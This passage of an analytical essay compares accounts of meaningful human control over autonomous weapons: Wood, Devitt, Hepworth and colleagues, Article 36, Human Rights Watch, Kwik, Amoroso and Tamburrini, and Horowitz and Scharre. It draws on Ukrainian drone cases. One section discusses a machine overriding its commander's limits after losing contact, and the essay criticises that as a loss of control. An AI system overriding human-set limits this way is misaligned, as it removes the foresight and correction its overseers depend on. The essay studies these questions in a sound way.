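Stricter conditions also make the weapon miss more tanks. If each of the first three sensors recognises a real tank 95 per cent of the time, requiring all three to agree lets about one tank in seven escape. Soft ground makes this worse, because a tank crossing it may cause hardly any vibration. Wood would let the user switch off the vibration sensor there. This makes the weapon useful again, but it then accepts one car in a hundred as a target instead of one in a thousand.

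Constraints can also work against each other. Launching at night keeps most farmers out of danger, but an ordinary camera picks up little in the dark, so the user may have to choose between having fewer people in the field and being able to check each vehicle better. This kind of choice supports Wood's claim that real decisions remain with the user. It also shows how much the user has to know: where the building sites are, when the farmers work, what state the soil is in and how each sensor fails.

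### Every armoured vehicle in one square

Wood's other main example is a combatant who sends a weapon to destroy every armoured vehicle in map square D-14. In Wood's view, the combatant willed each of those attacks, although he never saw the vehicles.

If it hits a bulldozer instead, Wood still counts the weapon as under control. The combatant intended to destroy tanks, knew that the weapon might confuse the two, took some precautions and went ahead, so he is responsible for the risk he accepted. Wood treats the mistake like that of a soldier who throws a grenade at enemy fighters and also kills a civilian.

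An armoured ambulance is a harder case for the account. Unlike the bulldozer, it fits the combatant's words, since it is an armoured vehicle in D-14. But the law protects medical vehicles, and a decent soldier who said "every armoured vehicle" wouldn't have meant to include it. People leave such exceptions unspoken because they expect whoever carries out the order to supply them, but a weapon applies only the exceptions that someone has written down.

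Wood partly answers this by suggesting that a weapon be loaded with markings it must not attack. A red cross would be an obvious one. But the anti-tank weapon as he first describes it has no camera, and it can't detect a painted cross by radar, sound or vibration. Its user would have to choose a place and time with no ambulances present, which is difficult during a battle. So the weapon extends the combatant's will only as far as he has expressed it in terms its sensors can detect.

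### Holding on to a target and searching for one

How much the user must express depends on how much he leaves open at release. He may pick out one tank, so that the weapon only has to reach it, or he may give a description that any number of objects could fit. The war in Ukraine provides examples of both.

Many Ukrainian drones have a function called target lock. The operator finds a target through the drone's camera and marks it, and software then tracks it and corrects the drone's course. If Russian jamming cuts the video or the command link, the drone continues to the target that the operator marked. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator and now an analyst in Ukraine's 413th Unmanned Systems Regiment, described the function in an interview with Business Insider in August 2026. HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* and UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА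 навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* both relay his account.

Zhluktenko said that operators often lose the signal shortly before impact, and jamming isn't the only cause. The Hornet, a strike drone, connects through a Starlink satellite terminal, and a steep dive can break the connection. Valle (2026) reported in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, an article in a Norwegian engineering magazine, that people still flew the drones by hand, while neural networks recognised objects and steered the last stretch.

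The operator of such a drone doesn't choose the moment of release. He can turn the drone away until the link fails, so enemy jamming may determine when his control of the flight ends. He has decided beforehand that the drone should then carry on rather than break off. The remaining flight is usually short. At 100 kilometres per hour a drone covers its last 200 metres in about seven seconds, and little about the target is likely to change in that time, though the software might switch to a similar vehicle nearby. This is the best case for the view that autonomy carries a decision forward, because the operator saw and chose the target, and the software only prevents jamming from undoing his choice.

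When a drone searches for its own target, the operator leaves much more undecided. In *Without GPS and constant communication*, a September 2026 report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, one expert describes an operator guiding a drone to the right area, where it searches for and identifies a target without him. Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst, told UNN that the software compares camera images with examples someone uploaded beforehand, then adjusts the engines or control surfaces to steer towards a match. He added that it doesn't understand the situation as an operator does.

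The expert also warned that a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own might develop an error on the way and endanger civilians or friendly troops. At 150 kilometres per hour, that flight would take an hour and twenty minutes. With target lock, human control comes mostly from the operator looking at the target. A drone that searches for its target needs all of Wood's constraints, because nobody has looked at the object it will hit.

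Ukraine's "Spiderweb" operation of June 2025 falls between the two. Ukrainian forces brought drones close to Russian air bases in lorries, and Ukraine claims to have hit 41 aircraft. According to Ukraine's account, as reported by UNIAN, some drones that lost their signal used artificial intelligence to continue along a planned route, and their warheads activated automatically when they detected a target. People had chosen the bases and the routes, but onboard detection determined when these drones struck. Few civilian objects on a military airfield look like a bomber, so the planners could foresee the results fairly well.

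It is unclear how often drones search for their own targets. Zhluktenko said every system then in use kept a human substantially involved, above all in choosing the target, and Valle's report is consistent with this. But UNN also quotes an expert who says software selects and recognises targets in practically every demonstration of a long-range strike on Russian logistics, and the drone maker who described the attack near Bakhmut in 2024 said AI had identified the targets. Most of these people are Ukrainian soldiers, manufacturers or commentators, and no outsider seems to have checked how their systems divide the work between humans and software.

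### Directives written in advance

If an earlier decision is to replace a live one, someone has to make it carefully and record it. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes a document for this purpose. Devitt is concerned with machines that operate much faster or slower than people. A cyber defence may act too fast for anyone to follow, responding before people have understood the attack. An underwater drone may do nothing of interest for days, and anyone watching it will stop paying attention.

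Her model is the advance care directive, in which a patient records what treatment she would want if she could no longer decide for herself. A person decides at one time, others act on the decision later, and the consequences may include death. An advance control directive would likewise record decisions in advance for a machine that is out of contact. It would describe the machine and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it suits, the missions it may perform, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, and the records it must keep for later review. It would also separate the functions that the manufacturer designed from the behaviour that the commander authorised. The directive bears on the gap in McFarland's argument because people would have to write down who decided what.

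Devitt considers the preparation as important as the document. Commanders would rehearse missions in simulation with lawyers, engineers and operational experts, slowing down fast systems and speeding up slow ones until a person could follow them. A commander given only part of the relevant information couldn't take full responsibility for the directive, just as a patient's consent is defective if her doctors misled her.

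The chance to prepare is a strong point in favour of this view, because a decision made earlier need not be worse than one made on the spot. A soldier under fire may be exhausted and have only seconds to decide. Someone who decides a week earlier can take advice, test the plan and reconsider. He reasons under better conditions, but the soldier has more recent information. Which advantage matters more depends on how closely events follow the plan.

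Devitt reports extensive evidence that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illnesses develop in ways that nobody discussed and people rarely plan in enough depth. She answers that autonomous systems are easier to limit than medical care, and that a machine can't change the decision or depart from what its commander authorised.

That reply is only half convincing. A commander can confine a machine to a few simple functions. But care directives go wrong mainly because the patient's condition changes, and a strictly obedient reader makes that problem worse. A doctor who sees that a directive no longer fits the case can call the family. The machine can compare its sensor readings with the scenarios in its directive, as Devitt envisages. It could break off if none of them fits, but only if its sensors detect the relevant change.

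The analogy is also weak because a patient's directive has authority over her own body, while a commander's directive affects other people, who haven't consented to it. Devitt acknowledges that commanders run less risk than patients, but points out that they still face legal responsibility and possible moral injury, the lasting distress of having caused wrongful harm. These are good reasons for commanders to be careful, but they don't replace consent. Devitt's conclusion allows for this, since she says that if the use of an autonomous weapon is justified in a particular case, it ought to have a directive, and doesn't claim that the directive justifies it.

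### From control to command

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, go further and want to replace the word "control". They define control as a relationship in which a person supervises a system and can intervene. They find it paradoxical to build autonomous machines and then restrict them in that way. They would instead treat the machine as a subordinate under mission command, a practice that many Western armies claim to follow. A superior states the purpose of a mission, its limits and the result he wants, and his subordinates work out how to achieve it.

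Hepworth and colleagues adopt Devitt's phrase but use a different method. Her directive contains well-bounded actions for a range of scenarios, whereas they delegate authority to the machine under the commander's intent. They accept that nobody may be able to predict what the machine will do in every circumstance, and hope to shape its choices through constraints and preferences.

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the difference with a fictional story in their chapter. A commander entrusts a wounded soldier to an unmanned ground vehicle. He chooses a route under tree cover and orders the vehicle to notify him, with a recommendation, if a deviation would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the only detour within reach adds 7 per cent. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour without waiting for an answer.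 The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves. Hepworth and colleagues present this as good mission command because the vehicle relaxed a constraint to serve the larger purpose.

With a casualty on board, that seems sensible. But suppose the vehicle is an armed drone and the limit is a boundary around a village. The drone loses its link, and its software gives more weight to destroying an enemy column than to the boundary. The drone crosses, and the user no longer has the constraint on which he based his forecast. This is incompatible with Wood's account, in which the user's control consists largely in limits that the weapon does not relax.

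Armies let human subordinates reinterpret orders because the subordinates share their commander's understanding of the purpose and are accountable for what they do. Hepworth and colleagues themselves report that mutual trust doesn't apply to machines, and that shared understanding and commander's intent apply only in some contexts. If "command" means setting firm limits in advance, it is a reasonable name for what Wood and Devitt already describe. If it means letting a weapon override those limits, the user can no longer foresee the effects of using it, and the term hides a loss of control.

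### What the defenders concede

Wood assumes that states, companies and soldiers act in good faith and try to obey the law, because, he argues, no standard of control would matter to people who ignored every rule. This assumption is fair for asking whether control without supervision is possible. It is less useful for writing rules for governments, since an army can claim that its users understood a weapon and its surroundings, and outsiders may have no way to check.

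The condition of competence is demanding too, because in a war where equipment changes quickly, users may find it hard to know a weapon well enough to foresee its effects. According to HuffPost, the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a guidance module that fits various models of drone. A pilot may know his drone well but know little about how a newly fitted module fails.

If a weapon learned in the field, even a competent user's knowledge of it would go out of date while it was in the air. Wood excludes such weapons and says that responsible use also requires narrow limits of place and time. McFarland would allow a weapon to learn if its developers could guarantee that whatever it learned stayed within the law. Nobody has yet explained how developers could guarantee this when an enemy is trying to deceive the weapon.

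Wood doesn't offer his account as an argument for using autonomous weapons, and he calls the idea of will-extending systems a first look that needs more work. A weapon can extend its user's will and still be unlawful. Someone who sends an anti-tank weapon over a busy building site, knowing that it can't tell bulldozers from tanks, controls it in Wood's sense and so can't blame the machine for the deaths.

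## The view that a human must control each attack

In Wood's example, a combatant makes one decision and his weapon then strikes each armoured vehicle in the square. Article 36, Human Rights Watch and the Stop Killer Robots campaign, which brought human control into diplomacy, doubt that one decision can cover so many strikes. They hold that a person must judge and control each attack, and that being in charge of the overall operation isn't enough.

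Supporters of this view ask governments for somewhat different things. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum for diplomats by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, argues that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons can guarantee meaningful human control. According to the clinic, the Stop Killer Robots campaign has called for a treaty that requires such control over the use of force and prohibits systems that operate without it. Article 36 (2024) would ban systems that target people directly, and wants a mixture of prohibitions and positive duties to secure control over the rest.

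### Two premises and four elements

*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016), a briefing paper for delegates in Geneva, starts from two premises. The first is that people broadly find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that someone who presses a "fire" button in response to a computer prompt, without "cognitive clarity or awareness", is not in control in any substantive sense. Without the second premise, an army could satisfy the first by having people press the button whenever they were prompted.

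Wood could accept both premises, since he also thinks that a person who presses the button may have handed over the decision. The premises don't specify how much control is enough, and Roff and Moyes expect governments to settle that politically. To help governments decide, Roff and Moyes list four elements that give people more control over any technology.

The first is technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent. A reliable weapon rarely fails, and its failures are not catastrophic. A transparent weapon lets the operator see the goals and constraints it is working under, on a display that suits real soldiers rather than an ideal user in a laboratory.

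The second element is accurate information about the outcome the user wants, how the weapon works and the place where it will operate. Article 36 adds that different people and machines may supply this information, but that it must come together at some point where someone can make an informed judgement. For example, if one officer knows the village and another knows the sensor's weaknesses, neither can make that judgement until they share what they know.

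The third element is timely human action and a potential for timely intervention. A person must start the weapon while the information behind the decision is still relevant. There should be some way to intervene afterwards, but Roff and Moyes allow "another system, process, or human" to do it, and they say that "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days. This is looser than critics tend to assume, since a timer that shuts the weapon down would seem to qualify, at least for a short mission. Article 36 is also cautious, saying only that a weapon that operates for a longer period may need some way for people to stop it.

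The fourth element is accountability. The people who plan and launch an attack must know that they will face consequences for what they do or fail to do, and so must the organisations that build the weapon and supply the information.

Article 36 thinks that all four contribute to the total amount of control, and that each must reach a sufficient level. It admits that nobody has said what level is sufficient. The list is useful for finding out what is wrong with a particular weapon, but without a defined level, two governments could apply it honestly and reach opposite verdicts.

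### Before, during and after an attack

Roff and Moyes divide human control into three layers. The first, before hostilities, covers design, purchase and training. Engineers can make a weapon predictable only under certain conditions, so it should come with guidance on where soldiers may use it. In the second layer, during the fighting, a commander applies that guidance when using the weapon at a particular place and time. The third covers investigation and punishment afterwards.

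Supporters of this view give most weight to the layer of the attack, and regard the other two layers as necessary largely because of it. Designers work too early to know where and when the weapon will be used, and a court can act only after people have died. Only the commander can compare what the weapon will probably do with what is at the place of attack.

Roff and Moyes also require this person to exercise control at the lowest level at which the law requires a human judgement. Armies distinguish the tactical level, where units fight, from the operational and strategic levels, where commanders plan campaigns and wars. A general who approves a campaign doesn't thereby control the attacks in it. Under this requirement, a weapon may not proceed from one attack to the next unless a person has judged the new attack and ordered the weapon to proceed.

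This is the rule that separates them from Wood, and it depends entirely on where one attack ends and another begins.

### How much counts as one attack

Under Article 49 of Additional Protocol I, any violent act against the enemy counts as an attack, even a defensive one. The definition covers a ship returning fire as well as an advancing army, but it doesn't limit how large an attack may be.

The advocacy group Article 36 derives a limit from the neighbouring rules. An attack is indiscriminate unless it is directed at a specific military objective, and an object is a military objective only if attacking it offers a military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Together with the duties to verify the target and to cancel, these rules seem to require a person to consider a particular objective at a particular time, which a commander can't do for objects that a weapon will find next week.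 Article 51(5)(a) of Additional Protocol I also supports this limit, since it forbids a bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town as one.

A larger unit also has legal support. Wood concludes from the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, which equates "attack" with "combat action", that the term can cover a concerted effort with many strikes. When Britain and several other states ratified the Protocol, they declared that they would assess military advantage from the attack as a whole and not from isolated parts of it. But neither source allows an unlimited unit. The commentary uses "combat action" mainly to explain that the definition covers defence as well as offence, and under the states' declarations the parts must still belong to one attack.

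Article 36 accepts that one attack may involve several uses of force against several objects, but thinks an attack must have some boundary in space, time or concept. Otherwise a commander could approve a large operation because its overall results looked acceptable, even if some actions within it were unlawful.

Treating several strikes as one attack can make it easier to overlook a strike that the commander should rule out. Suppose a weapon is to destroy ten tanks spread over a district. Nine are in open fields, where the commander expects no civilian harm. The tenth is beside a clinic, and he expects a strike on it to kill eight civilians. If he treats the ten strikes as one attack, he weighs eight civilian deaths against ten tanks and might find that acceptable. If he considers each tank separately, nine strikes are easy to justify, but the tenth would kill eight civilians to destroy one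 tank, which many officers would call excessive.

Article 36 fears that autonomous weapons will gradually expand what counts as a single attack. An army that sends a machine to hunt radars for a week could call the whole week one attack because it gave only one order. If armies did this often enough, they would change what the law requires without anyone amending it. In national weapons reviews, governments check whether a new weapon can be used lawfully. Article 36 argues that these reviews can't prevent the change, because the weapon would alter the test that reviewers apply. For the same reason, Roff and Moyes don't think it is enough to say that autonomous weapons must comply with the law.

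Jonathan Kwik, a researcher on the law of war at the Asser Institute in The Hague, has tried to define "attack" more exactly. In *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack* (2024), he argues that disagreement over the word is an underappreciated part of the controversy. The Asser Institute (2024) illustrates his work with an example in which the number of attacks depends on how the word is read. A commander activates a weapon twice in one day. At noon it fires seven shots at the four tanks of a platoon, and at three o'clock it fires six shots at four tanks that guard the main routes of a city.

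| What counts as one attack | Attacks that day | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Each shot | 13 | Autonomous weapons become impossible to use lawfully |
| All shots at one target | 8 | Someone must judge every tank |
| Strikes close together in time and space (Kwik's reading) | 5 | Someone must judge each cluster of strikes |
| Each activation | 2 | One judgement covers everything until the weapon stops |

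Kwik presumably reaches five by counting one attack on the platoon and one on each of the four tanks, which stand on different roads. He rejects the readings at both extremes as inconsistent with the law and with how armed forces apply it. On his account, the commander's duties to verify targets and to cancel attacks arise again for each new cluster.

Kwik's reading is the most convincing of these. It explains why a salvo at a column of tanks needs only one judgement but a weapon that crosses a province needs several. It fits what Article 36 says about boundaries and doesn't contradict the sources that Wood cites. One drawback is that what counts as close depends on the context, so a commander can't look up a distance or a number of minutes.

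### Killing by description

The legal argument could in principle allow a very accurate machine to kill people, provided someone had judged each attack. Some campaigners object even to that, saying that a person should not die because a sensor matched him to a description.

Human Rights Watch and IHRC base this objection on human dignity. They argue that a machine can't comprehend the value of a life or what its loss means, so letting it decide who dies treats the victim as less than a person. They add that soldiers feel the weight of killing, and that empathy sometimes stops them. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, warned that delegating the decision removes "a moment of deliberation" where one would have been possible. The Holy See told the Geneva talks that "prudential judgement", the ability to apply general principles and past experience to a particular case,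 "cannot be put into algorithms".

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gives a more exact version of this view, which *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) discusses. He believes that even enemies must acknowledge each other as persons, and that a decision to kill must be compatible with that relationship. When an autonomous weapon attacks, nobody has decided that this particular person should die, so the relationship is missing. On this version, the attack is wrong even if the weapon never makes a mistake, such as hitting a civilian.

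Susanne Burri, another philosopher, argues that a robot that attacks an enemy combatant because of its algorithms isn't being disrespectful, just as a lion that hunts its prey isn't. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that she reduces a decision about a life to a check on whether the target is legitimate. They have a point, since a soldier who may lawfully shoot an enemy can still decide to spare him. Sparrow also criticises the attitude to the victim of the people who sent the robot, and the lion comparison doesn't address this because a lion has no commander.

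Artillery is a harder problem for the dignity argument. Gunners shell positions without knowing who is in them, and nobody considers each person killed individually. Either this violates dignity, in which case the argument applies to much of modern warfare as well as to autonomous weapons, or the lack of an individual decision isn't enough to violate dignity.

One could answer that the gunner chooses a place, and anyone killed there dies because of where he is, whereas an anti-personnel weapon with a target profile kills him because of a feature of his body or behaviour that a sensor can measure. Many people find that worse, although the victim may not, and it isn't obviously worse than being killed by a random shell fragment. The objection is also weaker if someone has looked at a group of fighters and sent the weapon against them.

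The argument is therefore more persuasive as a reason to ban weapons that target people than as an account of control in general, because missiles and radars have no dignity, although a radar's crew does. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) takes roughly this position. It supports a ban on targeting people with weapons whose users don't stipulate the specific times and places at which force will be applied, but stresses that the ban wouldn't address all the urgent concerns about autonomous weapons.

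The same ban also has practical grounds. Human Rights Watch (2020) notes that fighters often hide among civilians and wear civilian clothes. This makes them harder to recognise than tanks. Whether someone is a legitimate target may then depend on his tone of voice or body language, which people usually understand because they can identify with one another.

### Different weapons, different levels of control

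Amoroso and Tamburrini, a lawyer and a philosopher of science, support human control over attacks but reject a single formula for every weapon. They argue that a standard satisfied once commanders have planned an operation would be too permissive, and that forbidding all autonomy would be too strict because it would ban missile shields that hardly anyone objects to. They propose asking first what purpose human control serves, and then how much control that purpose requires.

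Amoroso and Tamburrini give the human three roles. As a *fail-safe actor*, a person prevents a weapon's errors from becoming attacks on civilians. Software makes mistakes that people wouldn't. Researchers trying to fool image-recognition systems have made them classify school buses as ostriches and turtles as rifles. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that even if machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers, they would make different ones, and a person could catch some of them. This assumes that the person has enough time and information to notice the mistakes, which is an empirical question about human supervisors.

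As an *accountability attractor*, a person makes it possible to assign criminal responsibility. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge. If a weapon does something that no one could have expected, the commander, the programmer and the official who approved the weapon can all plead ignorance. Human Rights Watch and IHRC add that the doctrine of command responsibility wouldn't help, because a commander can't prevent or punish the acts of a machine that operates independently. They would make it an offence to use a weapon without meaningful control, even if nothing went wrong.

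Burri thinks that the gap closes if commanders use such weapons only where they can tell that the conditions for permissible killing hold. A commander who uses one elsewhere is responsible for the result. Amoroso and Tamburrini test this with a definition of control by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A commander controls an outcome if there is an order he can give that meets two conditions:

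- if he gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations
- if he didn't give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them

To know that he has this control, the commander must be confident that the battlefield matches his picture of it in every relevant respect. He may well be confident when a missile flies for half a minute towards a warship. He can't be so sure with the newer Harpy NG, which can search for up to nine hours, because the enemy may move a radar next to a school in that time. Burri could answer that a commander who isn't sure shouldn't launch it, and is to blame if he does. Her answer explains why a reckless commander is to blame, but it doesn't help much when a careful commander had good reason to be confident and was wrong. In that case, though, it isn't clear that anyone deserves punishment.

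The last role is *moral agency enactor*. A person, not a machine, makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. This is the dignity argument stated as a duty for that person.

Amoroso and Tamburrini then use a scale, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, which runs from most human control to least:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
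3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. Software selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can override it.
5. Software selects and attacks targets on the basis of goals set earlier, with no further human involvement.

Every weapon would need level 1 or 2 human control by default. States could allow less control only by agreeing internationally on exceptions, which would depend on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works.

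| Weapon and setting | Level required | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Any weapon without an agreed exception | 1 or 2 | Caution while its behaviour is uncertain |
| Weapons that loiter, learn or swarm | 1 or 2, in principle | Their behaviour is harder to predict |
| Planned strikes on targets already known and mapped | 3 | People chose the targets, so the operator only confirms that nothing relevant has changed |
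| Attacks on people or crewed targets where there are no civilians, such as deserts or the high seas | 3 | Someone must check for the wounded and those who surrender |
| Purely defensive systems that hit only objects, such as Iron Dome | 4 | The targets are incoming shells and missiles |

They consider level 5 incompatible with meaningful human control, unless the limits on time and space are so tight that each targeting decision can be reliably traced to a person. Their earlier paper, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, was slightly more permissive about level 4, allowing it for the defence of any site or vehicle with people in it. The later version excludes defences that shoot at human attackers.

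Amoroso and Tamburrini judge two uses of guided missiles differently. In the first, an operator fires a salvo at one line of enemy tanks, and the missiles coordinate so that no two hit the same tank. Each missile technically selects its own target, but the order is so precise that they attribute the decisions to the person who launched the missiles. In the second, the British Brimstone missile searches a "kill box", an area that the operator marks out, and attacks what it finds there. They consider this a borderline case but would not make an exception for it, because in their view the operator's decision is not connected to the individual target. They note that an early Brimstone, which could only work autonomously, didn't satisfy the rules of engagement for Afghanistan, and that the Royal Air Force had it modified so that a person could pick the target by laser.

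That history is good evidence that one air force, in one war, wanted more human control than the missile offered, but it doesn't establish that a kill box is always unacceptable. In Afghanistan, enemy fighters moved among civilians and had no columns of tanks. Using the same missile over a front line full of armour would raise different questions, as Amoroso and Tamburrini's emphasis on context suggests.

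Amoroso and Tamburrini's default rule has a political weakness too. A country under rocket fire would need other governments to agree to an exception before its missile shield complied with the rule, and a rival could refuse. They accept this because the opposite default would let a state field a new weapon first and argue about it later. Existing shields would probably be among the first exceptions, since their use has gone unchallenged, but a new type of defence might have to wait for years.

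### A ban in disguise?

Wood objects that meaningful human control, as Article 36 and Human Rights Watch present it, is more a ban on autonomous weapons than a condition for using them. If a person must directly control each attack, nobody may use a weapon that runs without supervision. The standard would also forbid anti-missile systems and the active protection systems that shoot down rockets aimed at a vehicle, both of which, he says, often work without a human in or on the loop. It would forbid some cyber defences too. He thinks it might even forbid ordinary weapons that scatter explosives over an area, because each impact could count as an individual attack. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) makes the related complaint that critics define autonomous weapons too broadly and misunderstand what the law of distinction requires.

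The charge of disguise doesn't fit Human Rights Watch, which openly asks for a ban, as Wood acknowledges. It is less clear whether that ban would cover missile defences. Human Rights Watch and IHRC said in a 2016 memorandum that engineers could develop fully autonomous weapons "within years, not decades". Navies had been using automatic guns against missiles since the 1980s, so the memorandum presumably referred to other weapons. But it relied on the word "meaningful" to separate the two kinds, and Wood is right that this gives a navy little guidance.

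The objection about scattered explosives fails against Article 36, because neither Article 36 nor Roff and Moyes treat every impact as an attack. Missile defence is a more serious test. Suppose a captain switches on an automatic gun because radar shows six missiles approaching. He has judged a particular threat at a particular time, and the engagement lasts perhaps a minute. On any reasonable reading that is one attack, and no one needs to approve each burst. If he leaves the gun on for a month, it may respond to several separate threats he didn't know about when he switched it on. Taken literally, Roff and Moyes's rule requires a new human order for each one, which may be impossible when a missile is seconds away. Amoroso and Tamburrini avoid this problem with an explicit exception that requires only a supervisor with a veto.

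Roff answered the broader charge in 2024, before Wood's article appeared. Her essay for CERL treats human control as a matter of rules and processes, and she insists that the idea was never an argument for direct physical control over weapons. She finds the talk of loops confusing, and warns that requiring a human to trigger every attack could lead armies to prefer an unguided bomb or mortar to a more accurate system that does less harm.

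Roff gives the example of an imaginary combat aircraft that flies to a set of coordinates, assesses the threats there, picks a suitable munition, fires it and returns home, all without anyone approving the shot. She says the aircraft could be entirely permissible under meaningful human control, depending on whether it complied with the rules that people had established. Because the requirement, as she describes it, could allow such an aircraft, it is not a ban in disguise.

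Her reply refutes the idea that someone must steer or approve every shot, but it leaves in place the rule about moving between attacks that she and Moyes stated plainly in 2016. If the imaginary aircraft destroys one air-defence battery and an hour later finds another 80 kilometres away, the 2016 paper requires a person to judge and order the second attack. In 2024 she writes more about authority and about which tasks a commander may delegate. She calls permissible delegation "the rub" but defers discussing it.

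### What remains in dispute

After these clarifications, the two sides agree on many ordinary cases. If ten tanks are in a small valley that the commander has just been observing, neither side requires him to watch each strike. Wood would let him send a weapon against them for twenty minutes, and Article 36 says it might be reasonable to attack the individual vehicles of a group in a bounded area that the commander knows about.

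Suppose instead that the commander sends the weapon across a whole province for a day to destroy any tank it finds. Article 36 would say he has lost control, because the weapon goes from one attack to another without human judgement in between. Wood would probably condemn the mission too, but as negligent use of a weapon that the commander controls.

Investigators usually discover negligence after people have died, and must then establish what a reasonable commander would have known. A rule that requires a new human judgement for each attack applies before anyone is harmed, and a government can build it into a weapon by making the weapon stop at the edge of an area or after a set time. The rule will sometimes stop a weapon that would have done no harm. Whether the rule is worth having despite this depends largely on how quickly a commander's knowledge goes out of date.

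Amoroso and Tamburrini have a smaller disagreement with Wood about the kill box. They think a link in human control is missing when the missile picks its own target inside the box. Wood thinks no link is missing, provided that the user understood the missile and chose the box with care. The law doesn't settle this, because under either reading a small enough box could contain a single attack.

Wood and Article 36 disagree most about weapons that target people. Wood asks whether the user foresaw and limited what the weapon might do, and his definition of autonomous weapons includes those aimed at people. Article 36 holds that killing a person by matching him to a profile is unacceptable, however much the user foresaw. Better sensors wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because it isn't about how often the weapon would be wrong.

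## The view that control is settled before release

Since 2012, Pentagon policy has dealt mostly with what happens before anyone uses a weapon: what the user knows and decides, who has approved the design, and how it was tested. The Pentagon has never required a person to judge each attack. Many officers and military lawyers think of control in this way. They agree with Wood that nobody needs to keep directing a weapon after release, but they focus less on whose will the machine carries out and more on what people must do before releasing it.

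Supporters of this view differ on who exercises control. Some focus on the person who fires the weapon. Others think that person may contribute very little, and that control belongs to the organisation that planned the strike.

### What the person who fires must know

Horowitz and Scharre arrived at their account in 2015 by comparing what campaigners had asked for with how armed forces already used their weapons. They concluded that meaningful human control has three components:

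1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
3. Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and instructors have trained the operators, so that the operators can control its use effectively.

Nothing on this list requires anyone to be able to steer or recall the weapon. Horowitz and Scharre think a trained operator has effective control over a fire-and-forget missile if he understands its limitations and how it will behave in particular surroundings.

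Horowitz and Scharre were partly arguing against the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts that had proposed stricter standards in 2014. The committee wanted a commander to have full awareness of the target area, be able to react to any change since the attack was planned, and have a way to abort the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre answer that people have fought without perfect, up-to-date knowledge of the target area since at least the catapult. If soldiers have hardly ever met a standard, it can't show what is new about autonomous weapons. They prefer Article 36's word "adequate" and suggest judging adequacy by whether the user knows enough to make an informed decision about the lawfulness of his action.

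That is a sensible measure, and they are probably right that governments are unlikely to adopt a definition that rules out weapons now in uncontroversial use. But past practice doesn't prove that the people who used those weapons had enough control over them. Armies laid anti-personnel mines for decades before most governments agreed to ban them.

A pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond the horizon, relying entirely on sensors and computers, shows how the components work together. He may have only seconds to decide, and he controls very little compared with someone swinging a sword. Horowitz and Scharre contrast him with a person who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on. Both respond to a signal from a machine, but the pilot combines it with what he knows about the missile, the possible targets and the wider situation, and he can decide not to fire.

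It is easy to underestimate how much this additional knowledge matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that the pilot's equipment labels 95 per cent of hostile aircraft as hostile, but also 1 per cent of civilian ones. If there are nine hostile aircraft and one civilian aircraft in the area, the chance that a contact labelled hostile is really civilian is about one in 850:

(1 × 0.01) / (1 × 0.01 + 9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.001

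On a busy air route with 99 civilian aircraft and one hostile one, the same label is wrong about half the time:

(99 × 0.01) / (99 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.51

The pilot's screen looks the same in both cases. If he doesn't know what else is flying nearby, he lacks the second component, however good his equipment is.

He can do little about the third component himself. Nobody test-fires the missile he is about to launch, so he relies on the engineers who tested others like it and on the instructors who taught him where it fails.

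Someone who launches a Harpy can satisfy the first and third components as well as the pilot can. The second is harder to apply. The pilot has information about one particular aircraft, even if a machine supplied it, while the Harpy's user knows only which kinds of radar it attacks and what is likely to be in the area. Horowitz and Scharre don't settle whether that is enough, or at what level people need control. They mention three possible levels: the rules of engagement (which tell soldiers when they may use force), the order for a particular attack, and the design of the weapon.

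### A new rule or a way of keeping the old ones

Horowitz and Scharre also ask what a requirement of human control would add to the law of war. Some people think it adds no new duty. In their view, the rules are the same whether a soldier kills directly, launches a weapon from an unmanned aircraft or activates one that selects its own targets, and human control is a principle of design and use that helps people comply. Others take what Horowitz and Scharre call a maximalist position. They see control as a separate requirement alongside distinction and proportionality, so a weapon without it would be illegal even if every strike obeyed the other rules. Some maximalists say that the requirement was always implicit, and that nobody had to state it while all force involved direct human control.

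Horowitz and Scharre take no side, but they ask the maximalists what would be wrong with an autonomous weapon that met all the existing rules. They find three possible answers. If the weapon malfunctioned, perhaps no one would be accountable for the deaths. Weighing civilian lives against military advantage is a moral judgement, and perhaps a person should make it even if a machine could get it right. Finally, the weapon might do enormous harm if it failed, even though it was lawful when working properly.

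Of the three answers, the moral one gives the maximalists the best reason for a separate requirement, though it is also the most contested. It is the only one that would still apply to a weapon that never went wrong, whereas better testing and tighter limits might deal with dangerous failures without any new rule.

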